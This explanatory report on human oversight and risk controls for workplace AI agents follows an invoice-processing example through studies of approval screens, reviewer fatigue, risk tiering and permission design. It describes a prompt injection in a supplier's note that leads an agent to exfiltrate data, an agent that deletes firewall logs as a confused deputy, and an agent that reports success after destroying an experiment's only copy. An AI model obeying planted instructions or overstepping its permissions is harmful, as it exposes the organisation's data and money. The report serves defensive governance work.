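IMDA wants approval requests to be short and clear. They should state the risk and perhaps include a confidence score, but leave out long logs and raw data. A simple yes or no is enough for access to a database. A reviewer may need to edit a plan before the agent starts, and a high-risk action may justify a written reason for the decision. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that requests should also show whether the user can undo the action.

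Many real requests give the reviewer much less information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of agents that work on people's files, uses the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but a user who approves it allows any code in the script to run.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the content of a request matters. In one scenario, similar to the invoice agent, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so only the file's history reveals the problem.

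The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four designs of approval screen. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them harmful.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
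| The same facts, with the combined consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The further gain from assembling them is uncertain. After adjustment it was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 3.8 points worse to 19.7 points better. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, the statement made no difference, and each group approved 7 of 30 harmful requests. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests.

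Hossain and colleagues recommend that an approval request quote the user's original restriction, show the exact action, state its combined effect, and link each claim to its evidence. Monitoring software, not the agent, should describe the action. For the invoice agent, a request could state that the payment is for £18,400, that the supplier's bank account has not changed since 2023, and that the contract expired in March. The agent can't leave out the expiry date if it comes straight from the contract system.

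### How Tencent and X0PA use checkpoints

Two companies describe their checkpoints in the Singapore framework. One is the Chinese technology company Tencent, whose engineers use CodeBuddy, an agent that can plan, write, test and deploy code. By default, it reads files without asking but needs approval to change them, and that approval lasts for one session. It also needs approval to run a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), but this approval is permanent for the project or the command. Network requests need approval too, and allow, ask and deny rules govern outside tools. Teams can loosen the settings for a prototype and tighten them for a project with access to live systems.

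Tencent's CodeBuddy explains complicated commands in plain language, including their side effects. If a command resembles one the user has already approved but looks suspicious, the system asks for approval again. This second check matters because a shell command can do far more damage than an edit to one file, yet its permanent approval lasts longer than approval for an edit. The explanation helps only if it is accurate, and Tencent doesn't report how often users caught a bad command.

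X0PA sells recruitment software with agents that assess and rank job candidates. Recruiters and hiring managers still decide whom to shortlist and make the final selection. They see matching scores and the reasons for the ranking, and they can override the recommendations. X0PA trains them to expect particular errors, such as misreading an unusual career path or poorly evaluating a candidate with little historical data.

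The training is specific enough to be useful, but the ranking still influences the decision. If 200 people apply and the recruiter looks closely at the top 20, the agent has in practice rejected the other 180. X0PA gives no figures for how often recruiters override the ranking or how far down the list they read. A company that ranks candidates this way could have recruiters assess a few low-ranked candidates without seeing their scores.

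### Seventeen hours of a clerk's time

Suppose the company wants the clerk's approval at three points on each invoice: when the agent selects the contract, when it matches the order and when it schedules the payment. With 2,000 invoices a month, the clerk would get 6,000 requests, which would take about 17 hours at 10 seconds each. In the same time, the clerk could instead review only the 200 largest payments for five minutes each.

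Ten seconds is realistic for a quick approval. People in Yan's experiment took about 8 seconds per approval, averaging 142 seconds for 18. But ten seconds leaves no time to open a contract. If the clerk took 33 seconds per request, the median for the best screen in Hossain and colleagues' study, the 6,000 requests would take 55 hours. In five minutes the clerk can read the contract, check the delivery note and look for earlier invoices with the same number.

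The drawback is that nobody reviews the other 1,800 payments. An attacker who guesses the threshold can send invoices below it, and an error that affects only small suppliers could continue for months. The company could instead use the 200 reviews to check the 140 largest payments, 40 atypical ones and 20 chosen at random. The random reviews would catch few errors, but they would give the company some idea of how often the agent is wrong on payments that nobody reviews.

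### How well people review

Automation bias is people's tendency to rely too much on an automated system and discount evidence that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that this bias persists with new AI tools, though its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. A related problem is approval fatigue, in which people stop reading approval requests after receiving many of them.

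Wrong AI advice can mislead experts too. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with advice from an AI system. In 67 of the 560 assessments with advice, their estimate crossed a 25% threshold. Correct advice fixed a mistake in 29 of these cases, and wrong advice replaced a correct judgement in the other 38. Those 38 cases are about 7% of all assessments, but the risk when the advice is wrong must be higher, because the total includes assessments where the advice was right. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

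In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, people reviewing approval requests stopped far fewer dangerous commands than an automated check did. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks without knowing which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

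Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most manual approvals with the automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had none of their own code at stake, and people protecting their own work might be more careful. But even if they caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

Reviewers did much better in other experiments. Yan asked 113 people without a software background to supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Those who had to allow or refuse every action blocked 59.6% of the excess ones. In Hossain and colleagues' study, people using the most effective screen blocked about 76% of harmful requests. Bad requests made up half of the total in that study and more than a third in Yan's, but Anthropic's testers saw only one in a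 whole session. The studies differ in other ways, so the frequency of bad requests may not explain the gap. Still, Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main danger when violations are rare, as they would be for a clerk supervising an invoice agent that mishandles one invoice in 200.

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. But the same users reject 39% of the agent's plans, perhaps because they pay more attention to plans or have more opinions about them. Many users avoid the requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes 105 of the 290 reported problems partly to the user's review. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request was uninformative. Some problems involved both.

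Users supervise agents differently as they gain experience. In Anthropic's earlier study of autonomy, new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary.

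That interpretation is plausible, but users don't always interrupt as a safety check. They interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, reports that those who watch the output and interrupt when necessary review approval requests less closely. Only 20% of the developers logged or audited the agent's actions. A developer who relies on watching can miss what the agent does during a coffee break, and may never learn of it without a log.

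### Telling a careful reviewer from a careless one

IMDA suggests two indicators of whether oversight works. The override rate is the share of actions that reviewers reject or change, and a low rate may mean reviewers are approving everything. The response time is how long reviewers take to decide, and a short time may mean they are tired or trust the agent too much.

A careful reviewer of an accurate agent would also have a low override rate. Suppose the agent gets one payment in 200 wrong and the clerk reviews 200 a month. A clerk who caught every error would reject one payment a month on average, and a clerk who approved everything without reading it would reject none. If errors are independent, the chance that a batch of 200 contains none is 0.995 to the power of 200, or about 37%. So in more than a third of months, both clerks would have an override rate of zero.

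Response time is a little more informative, at least at the extremes. A clerk who releases 40 payments in a minute can't have read the contracts. Otherwise, a slower response doesn't always mean a better decision. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people decided faster and approved fewer harmful requests with the assembled statement than with the log. A long response time may also mean that the clerk was interrupted.

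Planted errors can distinguish the two clerks. The company would insert false payment requests that look real, such as one that cites an expired contract, and count how many the clerk rejects. The payment system must not be able to carry out these requests. Anthropic's experiment took this precaution by changing only the text that testers saw, so their approval could never run the dangerous command. The company should also track how many legitimate payments the clerk rejects, since a clerk who rejects everything would catch every planted error.

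Five planted errors a month would take about 25 minutes to review and give the company 20 results after four months. That is a small sample, so if the clerk caught 12 of the 20, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. This is enough to identify a clerk who catches almost nothing, but not to rank two good ones. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, and they may make the clerk more alert than usual, which would distort the test but help in daily work.

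Reviewers' own reports of how much control they have are a poor measure of whether oversight works. Participants in Yan's experiment reported high control under all three permission designs, including one in which they blocked far fewer of the excess actions.

### Loss of skill

A reviewer also needs to know what a correct result looks like. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of workplace agents into 15 categories, based on documented incidents and 8,356 scenarios that a language model generated from descriptions of 2,078 computer-based job tasks. Erroneous actions by the agent made up 30.6% of the generated scenarios, followed by "capability erosion", the gradual loss of workers' skills and judgement, at 21.3%.

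In 97% of the capability erosion scenarios, the agent assists a worker rather than replacing one. Most of these scenarios describe people who stop questioning or checking what the agent produces. Full automation shifts the risks towards the organisation, and 91% of the financial loss scenarios involve an agent that does the task alone. Keeping a worker involved therefore changes which risks the organisation has to manage, rather than simply reducing them.

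These percentages describe what a model wrote when researchers prompted it to imagine risks. La Malfa and colleagues acknowledge that they are not estimates of how often anything happens at work. The 45 workers who rated a sample of the scenarios found them plausible (4.03 out of 5 on average), but plausible scenarios can still be rare. The taxonomy is more useful as a checklist, especially for slow harms that may never appear in an incident database.

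Tomašev and colleagues apply an older argument about loss of skill to agents. When automation handles the routine work, people step in only for difficult cases and failures, but they learn to handle those cases by doing the routine work. IMDA adds that agents often take over the entry-level tasks on which new employees train, and warns that staff may then be unable to run a critical process by hand if the agent fails. A clerk who joined after the invoice agent was introduced may never have matched a partial delivery to an order, yet would have to judge the agent's match and do the work during an outage.

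Tomašev and colleagues suggest deliberately giving people some tasks that the agent could have done. The clerk could process 40 invoices a month from scratch, without seeing the agent's answers. At 10 minutes each, this would add almost seven hours to the 17 hours of review. But the company could also compare the clerk's results with the agent's, which would provide an independent check on both.

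### Fewer checkpoints or constant approval

The argument for fewer checkpoints is that people have limited attention. When requests are nearly always harmless, people learn to approve them without reading, and the decline from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment is consistent with this. Some users turn the requests off, which leaves them less protected than they would be with a few well-chosen checkpoints. Tomašev and colleagues recommend letting low-risk steps proceed and requiring more effort from the reviewer when the stakes or the uncertainty rise. *From Delegation to Action Approval* similarly recommends letting low-risk actions proceed, requiring approval for risky ones, and making some actions impossible for the agent to perform.

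Yan's experiment is the best evidence against assuming that people make better decisions when they get fewer requests. One group had to allow or refuse each of the 18 actions. For another group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and passed on the other ten, including all seven excess ones. This second group blocked 53.9% of the excess actions, slightly less than the 59.6% blocked by the group that reviewed all 18.

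Another group set rules in advance to allow, ask about or forbid spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them later, and they approved two-thirds of the excess actions they saw. After adjustment, their blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the group that decided on every action.

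Sessions averaged 11 minutes, including the questionnaires, so fatigue had little time to develop. Some of the excess actions were also fairly reasonable, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which most people in every group approved. Yan also recruited part of the group with standing rules later than the others. The experiment therefore doesn't refute the case for fewer checkpoints over a month of invoices, but it shows that removing requests is not enough by itself.

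People seem to examine plans more closely than individual steps, but someone who approves a plan at an early checkpoint can't know what the agent will read later. In Hossain and colleagues' auditor scenario, the user could have approved a sound plan before the agent reached the supplier's note. The company would still need a check just before the payment, after the agent's earlier choices have taken effect but before the money leaves.

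None of these studies directly compares many quick approvals with a few long reviews in the same total time, which is the choice the invoice company faces. The longer reviews look like the better use of 17 hours, because 10 seconds is too short to discover that a contract has expired. But that choice is defensible only if something other than the clerk protects the 1,800 payments that nobody reviews. Anthropic's automated check missed 11% of the dangerous commands in its own test, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. For the invoice agent, a payment system that refuses to pay any account not already on file would protect both small and large payments, even when the clerk is tired.

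## Scoring a proposed agent and deciding how much it may do

How much a clerk has to check depends on what the company lets the invoice agent do. IMDA advises organisations to weigh the risks of a proposed use against its benefits, and lists ten factors that affect the risk, five for the impact of a failure and five for its likelihood. It gives no scale or weights, so each deployer has to choose its own.

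### Scoring the invoice agent twice

Suppose the company is considering two versions of the agent. Both read the mailbox, contracts and orders, and both email suppliers. One schedules payments itself. The other only prepares payments, and a clerk releases them. On a simple scale, the company might rate them like this:

| Factor | What raises the risk | Can pay | Cannot pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Impact** | | | |
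| Domain and use | Errors are costly, or important processes depend on the agent | High | High |
| Sensitive data | The agent reads personal or confidential data, especially if it has lasting memory | High | High |
| Access to external systems | The agent could leak data to them or overload them | Medium | Medium |
| Scope of actions | The agent can change data or choose from many actions | High | Medium |
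| Reversibility | People cannot easily undo what the agent does | High | Medium |
| **Likelihood** | | | |
| Autonomy | The agent chooses its own steps instead of following a procedure | Medium | Medium |
| Task complexity | The task has many steps or needs careful analysis | Medium | Medium |
| Exposure to external systems | Outsiders control some of what the agent reads | High | High |
| Third-party operation | A vendor runs the agent and reveals little about it | Medium | Medium |
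| System complexity | Several agents interact or make decisions together | Low | Low |

Only the ratings for scope and reversibility change. Removing payments narrows the scope, but the change in reversibility matters more, because a clerk can delete a wrong draft, whereas the company may never recover money sent to a criminal. Alternatively, the company could let the agent schedule payments and have the bank hold each one for two days. The agent's scope would stay as wide, but the company could cancel a wrong payment if somebody noticed it during the hold.

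Reversibility doesn't fall to "low", because the agent still emails suppliers, and IMDA gives an email to an outsider as an example of an action that is hard to reverse. Payments are difficult to classify. IMDA lists them as irreversible, but *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), which sorts deployments into four tiers by the consequences of failure, puts financial account management in a tier for harm that is "significant but recoverable". Both descriptions can be right, because a regular supplier will probably return a £5,000 overpayment but a fraudster won't.

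The likelihood ratings stay the same because an agent that cannot pay invoices will misread them just as often. Fewer of its mistakes will lead to wrong payments, depending on how many the clerk catches.

### Combining the scores

The simplest way to combine the ratings is to average them. If low counts as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3, the agent that can pay averages 2.4 and the agent that cannot pay averages 2.2. Averaging hides most of the difference between the two agents because eight of their ratings are the same.

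*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions. A single 3 puts the agent in the highest of three tiers, whatever its average. Liu and colleagues argue that no number of low-risk properties should offset one high-risk property. For example, a system that only advises people averages 1.42 but is still in the top tier if it handles regulated data. Agents in that tier need controls such as outside validation and continuous monitoring, and may need the board's approval.

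Liu and colleagues' rule makes a serious risk hard to overlook, but it would put both invoice agents in the top tier because both can send data to outsiders. Of the seven typical agents they score, four land in the top tier, three in the middle and none in the lowest. The average score has no effect on the tier under their published rules, because one score of 2 is enough for the middle tier and an agent with no score above 1 can only average 1.

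Scoring is also subjective, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Their rubric gives a 3 for full authority to execute transactions, yet they score their typical transaction agent, which handles purchases and payments, at 1 for both authority and reversibility. The agent falls in the middle tier, below the system that only gives advice. A second person might have questioned those scores. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes that the business owner assign the impact score and that the chief risk officer, or a delegate, countersign it.

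### Scoring actions instead of agents

Dayos, a Singapore company that automates business software, scored individual tasks. It replaced its IT helpdesk system with an agent that receives every internal request. According to its case study in the Singapore framework, Dayos first asked, for each type of ticket, how bad a mistake would be, whether somebody could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

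| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Proposes a solution and adjusts it until the user confirms; a reviewer audits a sample biweekly |
| 2: moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Failed connections between systems, changes to the list of accounts | Finds the probable cause and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve |
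| 3: high severity, limited reversibility | 10% | Security changes, changes to permissions, releases to live systems | Nothing; people handle these |

Dayos retired the old system in 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. It reports no error rates, so the benefit is clearer than the risk. Some of the classifications are also debatable. For example, an engineer can withdraw access that the agent should not have granted, but the person may already have read the data.

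The company with the invoice agent could sort actions in a similar way. The World Economic Forum recommends a written authorisation for each agent in each workflow, which divides its actions into permitted, conditional and prohibited ones. For the invoice agent, this might be:

- **Permitted:** read the order and the relevant contract, match the invoice, and prepare a payment.
- **Conditional on a clerk's approval:** release a payment or email a supplier.
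- **Prohibited:** create a supplier or change a supplier's bank details.

This separates the two versions of the agent much better than an overall score, because the power to pay has its own entry. The company also records in the authorisation what evidence it needs before giving the agent more authority. For example, it might let the agent send routine requests for missing order numbers after three months of accurate drafts.

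The World Economic Forum advises teams to specify an agent's architecture before they settle its risk classification, because the agent's risks can change with its tools, memory and approval points. A team will probably score a design, change it and score it again.

### How MSD and OCBC use limits on autonomy

Scores can also determine how much scrutiny a proposal receives. MSD, which has 75,000 employees, grades agents on five levels of agency that take into account what an agent may do, how closely people oversee it and which data it uses. Agents at the lower levels get a quick review, and those in the middle need an AI impact assessment. Higher levels require a review of how the agent fits into the company's systems, with testing where appropriate. Before allowing the highest levels, MSD wants software in place that enforces its policies while the agent runs.

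This lets reviewers spend their time on the agents that need it. But the result depends on an accurate description of the agent, and a team in a hurry has a reason to choose a lower level.

Bank of Singapore, a private bank owned by OCBC, gives its agents little authority in a field where mistakes are serious. The agents help staff prepare memos that explain the source of a customer's wealth. They extract information from documents such as tax submissions and company reports, draft the memo and check it. Each agent has a narrow task and starts only when a fixed workflow triggers it. The agents cannot decide whether to accept a customer or grant credit.

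Under IMDA's factors, the domain and the data remain high-risk, but the agents' actions are limited and easy to correct. The main danger is that staff approve a misleading draft, such as a memo that reads well but leaves out a property sale. OCBC therefore has people check the work both after the agents assess the documents and before final approval.

### Why likelihood is hard to estimate

A deployer can judge most of the impact factors from a list of the agent's tools and data, but must forecast likelihood. Suppose the invoice agent needs 20 steps for an unusual invoice and gets each step right 99% of the time. If errors are independent, the chance that it gets all 20 right is 0.99^20, or about 82%, so it would mishandle nearly one unusual invoice in five. To mishandle only one in 200, it could make no more than about one error in 4,000 steps.

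However, errors are rarely independent. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents that perform long tasks, calls independence "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science, and found that a wrong step made the next step roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong.

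One reason is that agents repeat and build on their earlier mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimates that something like this occurred in about 20%, 33% and 48% of failures on three sets of test tasks. The estimates are rough, because whether a single step was correct is often a matter of opinion.

This dependence doesn't necessarily make the 82% figure too high. If errors cluster, more runs may contain no errors, while the runs that go wrong contain several. *The Horizon Gap* concludes that runs tend to go either well or badly wrong, and that researchers cannot yet reliably predict which.

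Agents can also recover from mistakes. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, they completed the task in 30.5% of the runs that included a mistake. If the invoice agent recovered as often, its success rate would rise from about 82% to 87%. But recovery depended on the task and on feedback from the environment. A coding agent may see a test fail as soon as it makes a mistake, whereas an invoice agent that uses the wrong contract may get no warning until a supplier complains weeks later.

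A successful result can also hide damage. In one run counted as solved, an agent deleted the only copy of an experiment to free disk space. An invoice agent could similarly pay the wrong supplier, notice, pay the right one and report success.

Errors may also repeat across invoices. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, warns that every copy of an agent can share the same flaw. If a supplier changes its invoice layout and the agent mistakes the subtotal for the total, it will probably make that mistake on every invoice with the new layout. An average of ten errors a month could mean none for three months and 40 in the fourth.

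The company should express likelihood as a broad range until it has tested the agent. A firm limit on payment size will protect the company better than an optimistic error rate.

### Adding deliberate attacks

Even an accurate error rate is a poor guide to the risk from attackers, because they look for the cases in which the agent fails. Threat modelling adds these cases to the assessment. IMDA recommends that teams describe specific attacks as sequences of actions, then use these descriptions to choose controls.

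For example, a dishonest supplier could add small overcharges to its invoices, with a different excuse each time, and then keep using whichever excuse the agent accepts. The supplier wouldn't need hidden instructions or access to the company's systems. A reviewer who looked at one invoice would see an error of a few pounds. A reviewer who looked at the whole sequence would see a steady loss, and might think of a control they would otherwise miss, such as a limit on the total unexplained difference for each supplier in a quarter.

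Repeated attempts also raise the likelihood of a successful attack, which is why Willison considers a filter that catches 95% of attacks too weak. If attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 20 malicious emails has about a 64% chance of getting at least one through. An attacker who learns from each failure should have a better chance.

Threat modelling can also change an action's tier. Dayos treats password resets as low-risk because mistakes are easy to reverse, but the user who requests the reset also confirms the agent's solution. If an attacker can pose as an employee, that confirmation gives no protection, and the risk depends on how the system checks identity.

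The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend using current lists of known threats, such as those from OWASP and MITRE ATLAS, a public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems. These lists help teams consider attacks they might otherwise miss, but they can't cover every new one, so IMDA advises organisations to update their threat models regularly.

### Activities that nobody can list

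Reid and colleagues raise a more basic objection to assessment before deployment. A conventional assessment calls for a full list of activities, but nobody can write one for an agent with a broad task, and the agent may behave differently when it repeats the same task. Reid and colleagues report that many agents never get past the experimental stage because risk assessors refuse to approve behaviour that they cannot describe or guarantee.

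The invoice company can partly answer this objection. If the agent has six tools, the company can list them, although they allow more than three quadrillion sequences of 20 steps. The company can limit the amount of each payment and allow payments only to accounts already on file. These limits apply whatever steps the agent took beforehand, so the company can know the worst that a single payment could do without examining every sequence.

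This works less well when harm comes from a combination of actions, as when the agent copied a telephone number from an invoice and the clerk later trusted it. It also does not work for a computer use agent, because even its individual actions are too varied to list.

#### Narrowing the agent

Organisations usually respond by restricting the agent until it fits a conventional assessment. Among the companies Reid and colleagues consulted, those with agents facing customers or other outsiders generally kept the agents' scope narrow. IMDA similarly suggests giving agents fixed procedures and separating their functions, so that an IT helpdesk agent does not also handle personnel matters.

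Narrowing an agent's scope leaves the assessor less to consider but removes some of the flexibility that made the agent useful. Suppose 300 of the company's 2,000 monthly invoices need judgement. If the agent may handle only partial deliveries and credit notes, it might process 180 of them and leave 120 for the clerk, who would spend 20 hours a month on them at ten minutes each. That may be reasonable in exchange for an agent the company can assess, and the company can compare those hours with the losses it expects to avoid.

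#### Approving each plan

Reid and colleagues also suggest that an organisation could approve an agent's plans instead of the agent. For a late delivery, the invoice agent might propose to pay half the invoice and ask the supplier when the remaining goods will arrive. The reviewer then assesses a short list of activities for one task, which is easier than assessing everything the agent might do.

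Many mistakes begin after the planning stage. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced the origin of the error in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The error arose while people or agents were defining the task or deciding what to do in 37 runs, and later in the other 58, most often while an agent was carrying out a step. Reviewing plans could therefore have prevented at most 39% of these failures.

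A language model did the classification, and most of the runs involved answering research questions, so the share could be quite different for invoices. The study still gives a good reason not to rely on plan approval alone. Wang and colleagues found that 72% of the failed runs contained evidence against the error before the failure, and that in 88% of those no agent acted on it. An invoice agent could follow an approved plan even after reading a delivery note that contradicted the plan.

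The company would also need software to stop the agent if it departed from the plan, and someone to review the plans. Reviewing 300 plans a month at three minutes each would take 15 hours. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest using a second agent to check new tasks against policy. This would save time, but the two agents might miss the same problems. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

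Plan approval therefore seems better suited to rare, large tasks, such as merging thousands of supplier records after a takeover, than to routine invoices.

The company could also treat the agent like an apprentice and extend its authority as evidence builds up. However, Reid and colleagues point out that an organisation cannot discipline an agent or hold it answerable. It would also take a long time to show that disasters are rare. To be 95% confident that fewer than one invoice in 10,000 leads to a disaster, the company would need to process about 30,000 invoices without a disaster, which would take 15 months. A new version of the model could make much of that evidence out of date.

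### Low-risk tasks only, or a tier for each risk

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners are stricter. They advise keeping agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, mainly because nobody can yet assess agents reliably. Security standards are immature, small changes in wording can alter evaluation results, and agents may behave differently during tests. If an organisation cannot estimate how likely a failure is, it makes sense to keep the impact small. Until methods improve, the agencies want organisations to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

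The same guidance also recommends giving agents more access and autonomy in stages, classifying their actions by risk, and requiring human approval for high-impact ones. This advice would be largely unnecessary if agents performed only low-risk actions. Perhaps the agencies mean that a low-risk task can include a few risky actions, or that the task should be low-risk once controls are in place. They set no threshold, so two organisations could make opposite decisions about the same agent and both claim to follow the advice.

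The argument for tiers is that many useful tasks carry some risk that controls can reduce to an acceptable level. IMDA leaves the organisation to decide whether to accept the residual risk. Tiered approaches can also be cautious. Dayos keeps its agent away from the riskiest 10% of tickets, and the World Economic Forum recommends starting with work where mistakes have minor consequences and are reversible. IMDA advises against using an unmodified version of OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform that launched with limited security controls, in systems that handle sensitive data or financial transactions.

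The disagreement is mostly about the middle cases, where an agent handles sensitive data or prepares important decisions under supervision. OCBC's agents would fail a strict test because they read customers' financial documents, although they decide nothing. The agencies' concern still applies here, because the customers supply the documents and have an interest in the result, so a dishonest one could try to manipulate the memo. But a dishonest customer could also mislead a human analyst, and the agents cannot approve the customer or move any money, so allowing them to draft under careful review seems reasonable.

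The case for strictness is stronger when an agent reads messages from strangers and can act on them, as the invoice agent can. Even without the power to pay, it would fail the agencies' test because it reads confidential contracts. The company could start with a more limited agent that sees only invoices under £500 from existing suppliers and the matching orders, and suggests a match to the clerk. That would come close to meeting the agencies' advice. The company would also learn how often the matches are wrong before deciding whether to give the agent access to the contracts.

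## Giving an agent an identity, permissions and enforced limits

The company's written authorisation prohibits the invoice agent from changing a supplier's bank details, but a document can't block the change, so the supplier database has to reject it. To do that, the database must identify the agent, check what it is permitted to do, and apply the rule whatever the model outputs.

### An identity, an owner and an entry in the register

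Often the quickest way to connect an agent is to give it an existing account. Suppose an invoice agent and three finance employees share an account called "finance", and someone uses it to change a supplier's bank details. The log doesn't show whether the agent or one of the employees made the change. If the company suspects the agent, it can cut off the agent's access only by changing the password for everyone. Unusual actions are also harder to spot, because an account with four users has hardly any normal pattern.

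If the agent logs in as a particular clerk, its actions appear in the log under that clerk's name, and the clerk may have to answer for a payment they never saw.

IMDA therefore recommends that each agent have its own identity, which it can prove cryptographically. In practice, the agent's software signs with a secret key, and other systems verify the signature. IMDA also wants a record of the capacity in which the agent acted, so the log would distinguish "invoice agent, for Priya, invoice 4417" from "invoice agent, acting alone". The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn against keys that never change or that several agents share. Someone who steals such a key can pass as a trusted agent, and software that looks for abnormal behaviour may not raise an alarm.

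A central register lists every agent with its permissions. Without one, an agent that an employee connected to the purchasing database for a weekly report could keep running after the employee leaves the company, using a key that nobody remembers. The Five Eyes agencies recommend denying access to any agent or key missing from the register, and regularly comparing the register with the agents actually running. The comparison can also reveal old entries whose keys still work. The agencies recommend a similar register for tools from outside suppliers, because attackers publish malicious tools under names that resemble those of legitimate tools.

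Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, suggest what an entry should contain. For the invoice agent, it might be:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Match supplier invoices to orders and prepare payments |
| Owner | The accounts payable manager, by name |
| Risk class | High |
| Tools | Read invoices, orders and contracts; prepare payments; draft emails |
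| Fingerprint | A code computed from the agent's instructions and tool settings |

The fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, which changes if anyone alters a single character of the text it is computed from. Software recomputes it at the start of each task and blocks the agent from starting if the result differs from the fingerprint in the register. A developer who adds a tool therefore has to register the agent again. But the fingerprint covers only the text used to compute it, so it may stay the same if the vendor replaces the model without changing its name, or if a false item enters the agent's memory.

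IMDA allows an agent's identity to belong to a supervising agent, a person or a department. For an agent that prepares payments, a named person seems the best choice, because someone has to renew or cancel its entry in the register. The register can also suspend the agent automatically when its owner leaves.

### The permission rule as sets

IMDA says an agent's permissions can come from its role or task, from the user who authorises it, or from a combination. As a rule of thumb, users should not be able to give an agent more rights than they have themselves. Together with least privilege, this gives a simple rule:

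Allowed actions = Role ∩ User ∩ Task

The symbol ∩ means "only what is in both sets", so the agent may do something only if its role, the requesting user and the current task all allow it. Suppose Priya, a clerk who handles British suppliers, asks the agent to process invoice 4417 from one of them:

| Action | Role | Priya | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read this supplier's contract | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
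| Read another British supplier's contract | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| Read a German supplier's contract | Yes | No | No | Refused |
| Prepare the payment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Release the payment | No | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Change the supplier's bank details | No | No | No | Refused |

Priya can release the payment herself, but she can't pass that right on to the agent, because its role doesn't include it.

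A shared account has every permission that any of its users needs, which is the union of their rights (User 1 ∪ User 2 ∪ User 3). Finance departments usually divide these rights so that no single employee can invent a supplier and pay it. If Priya, her manager and the person who maintains supplier records all use the "finance" account, that account can create a supplier, enter its bank details and release a payment. A single malicious email could then lead an agent using the account to do all three.

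The task is the hardest of the three sets to define. If the model chooses which contracts the task requires, it sets its own limits. If software selects them by supplier number instead, Priya will have to add a merged supplier's old contract herself, which takes time on the very invoices the company wanted an agent to handle.

It's also not always clear who the user is. When an incoming invoice triggers an agent, no employee has asked for anything, and the supplier who sent it must not count as a user with rights. The finance manager could sign a standing mandate for such cases that allows the agent only to read the invoice, look up one contract and one order, and prepare a payment.

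The rule can block reasonable work too. A clerk who isn't allowed to open contracts couldn't ask the agent to check a price against one. The company could build a tool that reports only whether the price matches, as it could for bank accounts. But the tool would have more rights than the clerk, so the company would have to make sure that no request could get anything else out of it.

### The confused deputy

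A program that has more rights than the person using it can become a "confused deputy", a term from a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy. The paper describes a program that could write to a protected folder because it kept statistics there. A user without that right told the program to store some output in the billing file, and the program overwrote the company's billing records.

Agents are unusually exposed to this problem because they take requests in ordinary language. The Five Eyes agencies give the hypothetical example of an agent that installs security updates and can therefore write almost anywhere on the company's devices. An employee outside the IT group asks it to install an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent installs the update and deletes the logs, because its own permissions allow the deletion and nothing checks whether the employee's permissions do.

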